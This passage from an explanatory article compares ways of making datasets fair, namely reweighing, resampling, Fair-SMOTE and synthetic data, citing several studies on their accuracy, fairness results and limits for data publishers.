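A general-purpose fair dataset tends to reduce accuracy a lot because traces of the protected attribute are removed from every feature. This protects every possible prediction, which is more than any single prediction needs. An employer who only wants to predict job performance loses accuracy to the removal of traces of sex that the model would never have used.

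Other comparisons support reweighing as a baseline. *FairBalance* (2021) tested it on eight datasets against Fair-SMOTE, which adds synthetic records by interpolation. On one measure of equality of odds, reweighing was in the best-performing group on six datasets and Fair-SMOTE on five. Reweighing was also among the best for AUROC, and it added at most 25% to the running time. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) found that reweighing improved group fairness on all three of its datasets. Another method, which learns a new representation of the records, got perfect fairness scores, but often by removing every positive label from Adult and COMPAS and making every label positive in the German credit data.

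### What a synthetic dataset can do that the others cannot

Thresholds and constraints work only if the person who builds or uses the model cooperates, which a publisher who releases data to strangers can't ensure. Sohn and colleagues argue that altering the data has a fundamental advantage here, since it can protect people regardless of the user's ethics or skill. It can also help when an organisation can't change the training procedure of an old system.

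Reweighing only partly meets this need. A publisher can add a column of weights, but users may ignore it, and some algorithms, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, can't easily use weights. Resampling solves both problems by using the weights to set how many copies of each record appear, but the publisher still has to release real people's records. A synthetic dataset is therefore most clearly justified when the publisher can't share the originals or supervise the users, and even then only if the generator protects privacy.

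Even then, the benefit may not reach every user. Sohn and colleagues tested an earlier method that alters photos of faces so that one classifier treats men and women more alike. It worked for that classifier, but when they trained a smaller network on the altered photos, its equality of odds did not improve. Their own method helped both networks, but it requires converting each new person's record in the same way as the training data, using the protected attribute. A user who has only the dataset can't do that conversion.

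Giving careful users a choice can conflict with protecting people from careless ones. Krchova and colleagues let the recipient choose the sensitive column, the target and the strength of the correction. That suits an organisation with several legitimate uses for the same data, but it also lets a recipient turn the correction off by setting its strength to zero. If the publisher trusts the users, it can release ordinary private synthetic data and let them make the correction themselves, with the reweighing and adjustments to predictions that Angelozzi and Arcolezi found most reliable on such data.
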